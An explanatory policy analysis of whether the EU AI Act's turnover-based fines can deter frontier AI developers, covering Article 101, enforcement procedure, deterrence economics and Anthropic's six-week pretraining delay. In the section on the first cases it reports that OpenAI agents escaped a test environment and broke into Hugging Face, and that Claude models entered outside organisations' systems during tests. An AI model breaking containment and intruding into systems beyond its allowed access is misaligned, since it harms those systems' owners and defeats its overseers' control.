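# Whether turnover-based fines can deter frontier AI developers

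## What the EU can fine frontier AI developers for, and how much

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 European Union law that regulates AI according to the risks it poses. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and power products such as chatbots and coding agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses its AI Office to supervise the companies that make these models. The companies have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, meaning its total sales revenue in a financial year, before costs.

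EU law often ties fines to turnover, especially in competition and data protection cases, because a fixed sum that would ruin a small firm might barely affect a large one. It is less clear that such fines work on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some are young and valued at many times their yearly sales, while others belong to groups with enormous revenue from unrelated businesses. To judge whether a fine would change what any of them does, one first has to know which conduct the Commission can punish and how large the fine can be.

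### Who owes the duties

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The rules bind any such company, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the model rules. A developer that builds its model into its own product and sells that product in the EU also counts as a provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that publishes the Act with commentary. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines extends the rules to models that a company uses in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

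Stricter duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act as adopted presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can add other models based on factors such as their measured capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

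*Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires every provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

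Article 55 adds the duties that matter most for safety. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; record and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

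Much of what the law requires is open-ended. Article 55 obliges a company to reduce risk but sets no numerical limit on how much may remain. The Commission can show fairly easily that a document is missing, but it will find it harder to show that a developer's risk assessment, which may run to hundreds of pages, was not good enough.

The code of practice, a voluntary EU document from July 2025, narrows the gap somewhat. Developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to a written framework that states which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. It also commits to reporting to the AI Office on each model with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in the summer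 of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have the same duties. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

### The ceiling and the grounds for a fine

The 3% figure is a maximum, and the European Commission may impose much less. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, the limit is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most €300 million. For smaller companies the limit is €15 million, which can be a much larger share of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30%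 of it.

Article 101 does not say which event the "preceding" financial year must precede, and this matters for a company that grows quickly. EU competition law has a similar ceiling, which normally uses the year before the fining decision. If the Commission and the courts read Article 101 the same way, a developer that triples its sales during an investigation also triples its maximum fine.

The Commission can fine a provider that has, intentionally or negligently, done any of the following:

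- broken the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the duties in Articles 53 and 55
- failed to answer a request for documents or information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, such as a step to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, the withdrawal of a model from the market
- failed to give the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate

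Only the first of these grounds directly concerns a developer's safety work. The rest, which carry the same 3% ceiling, protect the Commission's ability to investigate and have its requests obeyed. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, stressed in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company risks a fine for refusing information or blocking an evaluation, whatever the state of its safety practices.

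This probably makes obstruction the easier kind of breach to punish, since the Commission need only compare what it asked for with what it got. The Next Web reported that the Commission sought access for months to Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release because of its hacking ability, before the company agreed in June 2026. If the Commission had already had the power it gained in August to demand access by formal decision, the same delay could have led to a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines, allows the Commission to ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced and that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging,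 so that the company cannot watch how the evaluators test the model.

On all of these grounds, the Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so an accident alone is not enough. If a model breaks out of a test environment and does damage, the Commission has to identify a duty that the company broke, such as the duty to assess risks or to keep the model secure, and show that it did so intentionally or negligently. Negligence is easier to prove. A developer that employs specialists in this kind of failure would presumably struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem, though no case has yet tested this.

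The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine, and the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made during an investigation or in a code of practice, but Article 101 leaves open whether these raise or lower the fine. A company could ask for a lower fine if it signed the code and mostly kept to it, but signing the code and then ignoring it arguably makes the company's position worse.

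These factors do not include the gain from breach, meaning what the developer saved or earned by not complying, even though the article requires every fine to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A fine smaller than the gain may not be dissuasive. The Commission could still consider the gain when assessing gravity, but the article does not require it to calculate the gain.

Article 101 is also oddly drafted on periodic penalty payments, which fall due for each day or week that a company keeps disobeying an order. It mentions them when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but the sentence that empowers the Commission covers only fines. On the plain wording, a developer that ignores an order faces a single fine rather than a charge that grows until it obeys.

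A fined company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount and can cancel, reduce or raise the fine the Commission set. An appeal therefore carries some risk for the developer, although the Court has rarely raised a fine in competition cases, where it has the same power.

News reports often mention a higher ceiling. In a July 2026 Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo put the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That ceiling applies only to practices the Act bans outright, such as AI systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or score them unfairly. A frontier AI developer could face it if its own chatbot did one of these things. The ceiling for breaching the duties in Articles 53 to 55 stays at 3%, however dangerous the model or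 serious the neglect.

### From a request for information to a fine

Before it opens a formal case, the European Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, ask for changes and, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, order interim measures. Complaints may also prompt it to act. It has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on someone else's model and suspect its developer of a breach.

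Imposing a fine requires a more formal procedure. The Commission first opens proceedings against the company. If it believes it has found a breach, it sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to reply. The implementing regulation guarantees at least 21 days to reply and limits the reply to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Only at this stage can the company see the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' business secrets blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted if they keep it confidential. The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the case.

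The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks a binding commitment, if it turns out to have supplied misleading information, or if the systemic risk from the model changes significantly. The last is a real possibility because developers keep giving their models new tools and abilities.

The regulation sets no date by which the Commission must finish, but a limitation period gives it five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Any investigative step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time the case spends in court. Suppose a developer ended a careless testing practice on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent it a request for information about the practice on 1 October. The Commission would then have until October 2031 to impose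 a fine, or until September 2036 if it took further steps. Once the decision becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money, and that period can also restart or pause.

These are maximum time limits, not forecasts of how long a case will take, but under them a fine could come long after the model in question has gone out of use.

### The first cases

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had asked selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the requests without naming the recipients, and said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

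More pointed questions followed in October about two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials quoted by Foo.

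Although OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission early, it still sent them formal questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews. The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies for all instances in which their models breached containment, whether any of these affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Members of the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, helped write the questions.

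An incomplete or misleading answer is now itself a ground for a fine, and may give the Commission a stronger legal basis than the incidents themselves. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the incidents. The companies also disclosed both incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine. The duties already applied, but no decision has settled whether the Commission can fine conduct from the year before it gained that power. Poor safety practices that a company continued after 2 August would not raise this problem.

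Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the Commission's public position that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet opened a fining case against either company, issued preliminary findings or set an amount.

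## How a fine is supposed to deter a company

Until the Commission imposes its first fine under the AI Act, its power to fine can only work as a threat. The standard account of how such threats work comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). It treats breaking the law as a choice like any other, which people make when they expect to end up better off than they would by obeying. Becker applied this to offences from murder to traffic violations, but in principle it suits companies better than most people, since companies exist largely to make money and keep accounts of what they spend and earn.

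### The basic calculation

A company that weighs money alone, and neither likes nor fears risk, complies when

p × F > G

where

- p is the chance that the regulator finds the breach and imposes a fine
- F is the size of that fine
- G is the gain from breach, including any time the company wins over rivals

The left side is the expected fine. A fine due in several years deters a company less than the same fine due today, so a full calculation would also discount for delay. For simplicity, we assume the company pays immediately.

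A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €10 billion last year would face a maximum fine of €300 million. If it thinks a breach carries a 30% chance of the full fine, its expected fine is €90 million. It would then comply if breaking the rule would gain it €50 million, but not if the gain were €150 million. Both the 30% chance and the full fine are assumptions.

Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimates of p, the probability of being caught, and F, the size of the fine. If the AI Office is better at finding breaches than the industry believes, its additional ability has no deterrent effect until the industry learns of it.

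A 30% chance of a €300 million fine and a 90% chance of a €100 million fine both come to an expected fine of €90 million, so a company that is indifferent to risk will treat them alike. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. The AI Act rules this out by capping fines. Once the invented developer's fine reaches the €300 million cap, the Commission can raise the expected fine only by making a fine more likely, which means more investigators and more evaluations.

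The trade-off also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its size, and that the reverse holds for offenders who dislike risk. American data on serious crimes suggested that offenders liked risk, but the boards of AI companies may view risk differently.

### Paying for the harm or removing the profit

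The inequality gives the fine that would prevent a breach. It leaves open whether prevention is what the law should aim at. The law could instead make the company pay for the harm it does to others and let it decide whether the breach is still worthwhile. These two aims call for different fines:

- harm-based fine: F = H / p, where H is the harm to everyone else
- gain-based fine: F > G / p

Dividing the harm by p, the probability that a breach is punished, makes up for the breaches that go unpunished. If the regulator punishes one breach in four, it must charge four times the harm for companies to pay the full cost on average.

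A company that faces a harm-based fine will still break the rule when it gains more than others lose. Many economists see nothing wrong with that, since the gain outweighs the harm. A gain-based fine makes the breach unprofitable whatever the harm, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the invented developer could save €60 million by skipping a set of safety evaluations, exposing other people to an expected harm of €1.5 billion. If the chance of a fine is 30%, the harm-based fine is €5 billion, but any fine above €200 million would be enough to remove the profit.

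The €300 million ceiling is too low to allow the harm-based fine. The developer's expected fine of €90 million is only 6% of the harm, but it exceeds the €60 million the developer would save by breaching, so the developer complies. When a breach does much more harm than it brings in, a fine far smaller than the harm can prevent it.

If the gain is larger, the fine needed to deter the developer can exceed the legal ceiling. If skipping the evaluations saves the developer €120 million, the fine has to exceed €400 million, which the Commission cannot lawfully impose. The Commission could still deter the developer by raising the chance of the maximum fine above 40%.

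A gain-based fine also leaves less room for error than a harm-based one. Suppose the regulator believes the developer saves €60 million and announces a fine of €210 million, which is just enough to deter the breach if the chance of being fined is 30%. If the developer actually saves €95 million, the fine is too small to deter it. A regulator that based the fine on harm could get its estimate wrong by half, set the fine at €2.5 billion, and still easily deter the breach. The Commission therefore has good reason to set fines well above its best estimate of the gain, up to its ceiling, particularly since developers know their own costs far better than it does.

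### When a fine works like a price

So far the company has treated the fine as one more cost, but the legal scholar Robert Cooter argued that the law often works differently. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, paid for doing something the law permits (such as a parking fee), from a sanction, imposed for doing something it forbids (such as a fine for blocking an ambulance bay).

Under a sanction, costs jump at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. According to a summary of the argument on Living Economics, an educational website, this jump reinforces most people's habit of obeying reasonable rules, so drawing the line in the right place matters more than getting the penalty exactly right. Becker's model describes the people who nevertheless treat a sanction as a price and discount it by the chance of getting caught.

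The AI Act's fines are sanctions in form, but its open-ended duties don't set a clear line between compliance and violation. Under the duty to reduce systemic risk, the chance of a fine presumably rises gradually as a developer cuts back its testing. Under such a duty, the developer can reduce safety slightly and accept a slightly higher expected fine, much as if the fine were a price.

A field experiment suggests that a fine can even weaken people's other reasons to behave well. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, a draft of an article published in 2000, studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa, according to the summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center. For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a small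 fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine.

Late pickups almost doubled after the centres introduced the fine, and stayed high after they removed it. The usual explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy cheaply. Their sense of obligation did not return when the centres stopped charging.

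It would be rash to apply this finding directly to frontier AI developers, because the parents faced a tiny fine and knew the teachers personally, whereas any board would take a €300 million fine seriously. The finding may apply better inside a company, where some employees do safety work because they think it is right. If managers start to discuss that work as insurance against an expected fine, they may drop it when it costs more than the fine they expect.

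When a fine is capped, making the rule it enforces stricter can also increase harm. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, show this with a model of a company that divides its resources between a useful activity and a harmful one. Without fines, the company in their example puts 36% into the harmful activity and earns a total profit of 5 units. The law then imposes a flat fine of 0.25 units if the harmful share exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 20%, obeying costs the company less than the fine, so it obeys. With a limit below about 10%, obeying costs more than the fine, so the company returns to 36% and pays. Lowering the limit from just above that threshold to just below it nearly doubles the harm.

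The hypothetical developer could react in the same way. Suppose a modest programme of tests costs €70 million and a thorough one €130 million. The developer's expected fine is €90 million, so it will run the modest programme if the law requires no more. If the law requires the thorough one, risking the fine is cheaper, and the developer then has no financial reason to run any tests. The Commission can reduce this effect by fining a developer that falls just short of the requirement much less than one that does no testing, since it has to take the gravity of a breach into account.

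### When the necessary fine is too large

The fine needed to deter a breach may be more than the company can pay. The law professor John Coffee named this the "deterrence trap", and his *No Soul to Damn* (1981) illustrates it with an example. If a company stands to gain $1 million from a crime and has a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $4 million. If the chance is 8%, the penalty has to exceed $12.5 million. A company worth $10 million cannot pay that much, so a $12.5 million fine deters it no more than a $10 million fine would. The threat of prison can deter a person who has no money, but a company cannot be imprisoned.

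Coffee doubted that borrowing the money or paying in instalments would help much. Banks are reluctant to lend to a newly convicted company that may soon face lawsuits, and a fine spread over many years costs less in today's money unless the court charges high interest.

Coffee thought the trap especially likely for safety offences, because they are easier to hide than the price-fixing that economists usually studied. A price-fixing cartel involves several companies and many employees know about it, whereas a safety breach can stay within one company, where the people responsible may honestly regard it as a judgement call. A thin risk assessment for an AI model fits this description.

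The legal ceiling on fines is far below the amount that would put the hypothetical developer at risk of bankruptcy. The developer could probably pay the €400 million fine needed to deter a breach worth €120 million, but the Commission cannot impose a fine that large. Coffee's trap applies fully where a model could do more damage than its developer could pay for.

Large fines also hurt people who had no part in the offence. Shareholders lose money, and workers may lose their jobs. Coffee argued that judges hold back from severe penalties for this reason. If companies expect such restraint, the fine (F) in their calculation is smaller than the figure in the statute.

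### Shareholders pay, managers decide

The inequality treats a company as a single decision-maker, but shareholders bear most of the fine while managers and staff choose whether to comply. A choice that is bad for the company can still be good for the people who make it.

Coffee gave the example of a crime with a 40% risk of detection, which is probably too high for the company to accept. But a middle manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of missing a profit target and losing their job. The company's conviction would affect the manager only indirectly, while dismissal would be a personal disaster, so breaking the law may look safer. Coffee thought most corporate crime began with middle managers, under pressure from senior executives who set the targets and did not ask how their subordinates met them. Engineers could also become so attached to a project that they suppressed bad safety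 results.

At a frontier AI developer, a launch date could create the same pressure as a profit target. A team that has promised a model by a certain month may play down a worrying test result, even if the company's leaders would have preferred a delay to a fine. But the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model at all, probably reach top executives, so Coffee's account of middle managers applies less well to them. A founder with a large stake also bears more of the company's fine than a salaried manager does.

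Economists have long replied that a company can solve the problem itself by monitoring its employees and punishing those who break the rules. Coffee answered that some misconduct is easy to hide even from the company, and that a company that doesn't much fear the regulator has little reason to look for it.

Shareholders may not want to look for misconduct if it remains profitable after the fine. Admati and colleagues also model how a company sets its manager's pay in that case. In their example, a fine that takes part of the profit from the harmful activity cuts that activity from 36% of resources to 26% if the manager's contract stays the same. But the fine also weakens the manager's motivation to work, so the company raises the manager's share of profits from 0.40% to 0.42%. The harmful activity then rises to 30%, and nearly two-fifths of the reduction in harm disappears. This can happen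 without the company telling the manager to break the law. The effect depends on the fine leaving some of the profit, because if the fine takes all of it, the company's best choice is to stop the harmful activity.

A fine on the manager personally could be a stronger deterrent, since a manager with 0.4% of the profits bears only 0.4% of the company's fine. Companies can weaken the effect of personal fines by giving managers more shares or insuring them against the fines. But Admati and colleagues find that a large enough variable fine on the manager still ends the misconduct if the company cannot insure against it. Article 101 of the AI Act provides for fines only on the provider of a model, so the Commission has to rely on the company to pass the pressure on to the people who make the decisions.

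### What happens when regulators punish companies

Researchers have tested these ideas on ordinary corporate offences such as pollution, fraud and workplace safety breaches. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) provides the most detailed results. It pools earlier studies and calculates average effects for different kinds of enforcement. Many of these are given as correlations, where zero means no relationship and a positive number means that more enforcement went with less offending.

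For punitive sanctions, which include fines and other punishments, the average effect across ten company-level results was 0.083. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so the true effect could be zero. Two results from studies that followed companies over time found a slight effect in the opposite direction. For combinations of several kinds of enforcement, the average effect across six results was small but statistically significant, at 0.114 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22.

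The data are too thin to establish whether mixed measures work better than punishment alone. The two averages are close, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. Most of the studies also had weak designs, and the less rigorous ones tended to find more deterrence, so the averages may be too high. The average for punishment could also be too low, because regulators punish the worst offenders most, which can make punishment look less effective than it is.

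The weak results for punishment do not refute Becker's model either. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders are generally unlikely to be caught and that fines are often smaller than the harm. If p × F was below G for most of the companies in these studies, the model predicts that the fines would fail. The results are therefore evidence about fines as regulators have used them, and a much larger or more certain fine might deter more.

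Scholz (1997) reported that American factories became safer after OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, inspected and penalised them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. This finding is harder to reconcile with the theory. One possible explanation is that the inspection and the penalty drew managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked. If so, the companies had not been weighing a gain against an expected fine.

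Inspections also stand out in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later article by the same group that drew on 80 results from 58 studies. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result was inconsistent across studies. Combined measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The article recommends regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by a mixture of other tools. This resembles "responsive regulation", an approach associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite in which a regulator starts with persuasion and gets tougher if a company resists. The Commission could take this approach using its powers short of a fine.

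Newer research has not settled the matter. Three members of the group published a plan for an updated review, *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020), but a database of such reviews still lists it as ongoing. In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) examined 33 studies that followed companies over time. They did not estimate the effect of fines, but they found that many companies offend occasionally, some offend repeatedly and others never offend. They also warn that regulation that managers see as unfair or excessive may provoke some companies into defiance. Fines that take the same share of turnover may therefore affect two companies quite differently.

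## What a developer gains by breaking the rules

The earlier examples assumed that a developer could save €60 million or €120 million by skipping safety evaluations. Testers' wages would be only a small part of that. Skipping evaluations mainly saves time, and when sales are growing fast, a few weeks can be worth more than the expected fine. The gain from breach, G in the inequality, therefore depends heavily on which duty the developer breaks.

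### Duties that take little money

An early attempt to price the duties is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, costed a draft article that it considered the toughest version then under negotiation, and counted only work beyond what developers already did. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, more than any model had used at the time, the extra work came to about €1.4 million:

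- €644,000 for evaluations by the company's own staff
- €410,000 for evaluations by outsiders
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

That is 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion a company would have needed to build such a model. The first item covers a little over five months of San Francisco salaries for two specialist researchers and three people doing legal and operations work.

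These figures are now largely outdated. They leave out the cost of securing a model and reporting incidents, and testing has become more demanding. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the code of practice calls for evaluations that bring out what models can do in practice, which takes more than a set of standard questions. Even if the 2023 estimate were forty times too low, the work would cost less than €60 million, well under the hypothetical developer's expected fine of €90 million. If the estimate were right, a 0.5% chance of the maximum fine of €300 million would make skipping the work unprofitable.

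Some documents cost little to write but can be expensive to disclose. A public summary of training content may help copyright owners sue, and an incident report gives the regulator a lead. Suppose the hypothetical developer has had a serious incident, and reporting it would raise the chance of a €300 million fine for poor security from 5% to 30%. The report might take a lawyer a few days, but it would add €75 million to the expected fine. Failing to report is itself a breach, so hiding the incident saves money only if the Commission is unlikely to hear of it from someone else. A whistleblower channel makes hiding it less likely to work.

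Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face, and could do so again (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

A wish to avoid disclosing information might also explain why xAI signed only the safety chapter of the code. If xAI had considered only staff costs, it would more likely have signed the transparency chapter and refused the safety chapter, which demands far more work. It may also have objected to the copyright commitments, or expected the open-ended safety commitments to leave it more freedom.

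### Why time is the expensive item

The costlier duties are those that can delay or restrict a product. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of safety measures, which include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and training the model to refuse some requests. A developer can also stage access, for instance by selling first to vetted customers and opening the model to others only after seeing how the first group uses it. The developer then delays or loses sales to the customers who have to wait.

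To put a price on this, suppose the hypothetical developer has grown so fast since last year, when its turnover was €10 billion, that it now sells at a rate of €40 billion a year. A new model would raise its sales by 10%, and it would keep 40% of the extra revenue after the cost of running the model. The new model is then worth

€40 billion × 10% × 40% = €1.6 billion a year

or about €133 million a month. The expected fine of €90 million is worth slightly less than three weeks of this profit, and the maximum fine of €300 million just under ten weeks. The savings of €60 million and €120 million in the earlier examples correspond to launching about two and four weeks sooner.

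The table below lists each gain and how likely a maximum fine would have to be to cancel it. The first two rows use the 2023 staff costs from The Future Society, and the rest use the hypothetical developer's value of time.

| What the developer avoids | Gain from breach | Chance of a €300 million fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and quality management | €0.4 million | 0.1% |
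| Extra evaluations, counting only the testers' pay | €1.1 million | 0.4% |
| Two weeks' delay | €62 million | 21% |
| One month's delay | €133 million | 44% |
| Six weeks' delay | €185 million | 62% |
| Three months' delay | €400 million | none is high enough |

The last four rows assume that the developer never recovers the sales it misses. This is roughly right if a rival will release a better model on a fixed date, because a month's delay then means one month less in the lead. If the model would sell just as well for just as long a month later, the developer loses only the interest on the money, about €13 million at 10% a year. But the loss could be larger than the table shows, since customers who switch to a rival may not come back. Losing 1% of existing sales for a year would cost the developer another €160 million at the same margin.

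More testing doesn't always delay a launch either. A company can run many tests while it finishes other work, and it can use a delay to improve the product. Testing is most burdensome when it reveals a serious problem shortly before the launch, because the developer then has to choose between fixing the problem and keeping the date. Coffee's account of managers under pressure to meet a target applies most directly here.

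A developer could also delay its launch only in the EU. If the EU brings in a fifth of sales, waiting there costs the hypothetical developer €27 million a month, much less than its expected fine. It might therefore obey the law by delaying in the EU while it sells the untested model everywhere else. Europeans would gain little protection from risks that cross borders, such as cyberattacks. A late European launch would not prove that the AI Act's fines had worked, since a company may also be worried about EU rules on personal data or competition.

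### How rivalry raises the price of waiting

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

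In a simple example, two rival developers each need another month to test a model properly. If only one waits, it loses €133 million of profit, and we assume that its rival gains the same amount. If both wait or both launch at once, neither gains at the other's expense. Each company is therefore €133 million better off launching at once, whatever the other does, so both launch without the tests, although waiting together would have cost them very little.

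With an expected fine of €90 million, both companies would still launch early, because doing so leaves each €43 million ahead. An expected fine of €140 million would make both wait, and neither would lose customers to the other. A fine can therefore be large compared with the industry's total safety costs and still be too small to deter any single company from breaking the rules.

Each company's decision also depends on whether it believes the Commission would punish its rivals. A developer that expects to be the only one investigated faces the whole loss from waiting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. EU fines can support such coordination only among companies that sell in the EU.

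Anthropic gave investors a more formal account in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US financial regulator on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In passages quoted by Lansing, the company said that the rules it advocates could affect how and when it develops or releases models and "slow our growth relative to competitors". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting independent evaluators work inside the company.

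Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we cannot judge from the warnings how likely a loss is. But a company also has little reason to exaggerate to investors how easily it could fall behind. Anthropic's sales offer some support for its worry about falling behind. Their growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after a period when, by Mowshowitz's account, its models had compared poorly with rivals' models. A seasonal dip and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept data from one of its models could also explain the slowdown, so we cannot use it to estimate what a month's delay costs.

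### Anthropic's six-week delay

Five weeks after it filed the prospectus, Anthropic did slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

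Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying a launch by the full six weeks would cost the hypothetical developer €185 million, about twice its expected fine. On that reading, Anthropic gave up more than it could have expected to lose in fines, though no law required it to.

The real cost may be much smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its current models and continued the rest of its research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the estimate, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is for capabilities rather than product launches, but it suggests that a company can make up much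 of the lost time through its other work.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for the later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that the pause was only one of several sacrifices, which included moving researchers to safety work.

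Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. This does not show that investors liked the delay, because the price moved for many reasons in the weeks after the company went public, and the essay about the delay also contained other news. But the rise would be unlikely if investors believed that six weeks would do the company serious commercial damage.

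Several motives other than fines could explain the decision. The founders may want to avoid a disaster. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, which for Anthropic include the long-term benefit of humanity. Better security also protects the company's product, which a thief could take by copying the weights. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies became more interested in a practice once candidates gave it as their reason for turning them down. The essay also proposes new US laws and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of them, so the company may have hoped to influence legislators.

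Pressure from Europe could also have played a part. The Commission had recently asked Anthropic what it had changed in its risk assessment and security since the summer's incidents, and Anthropic could now cite a pause for that kind of work. But the AI Act did not require the pause, and Amodei wrote of holding the company to a higher standard of safety when he explained it.

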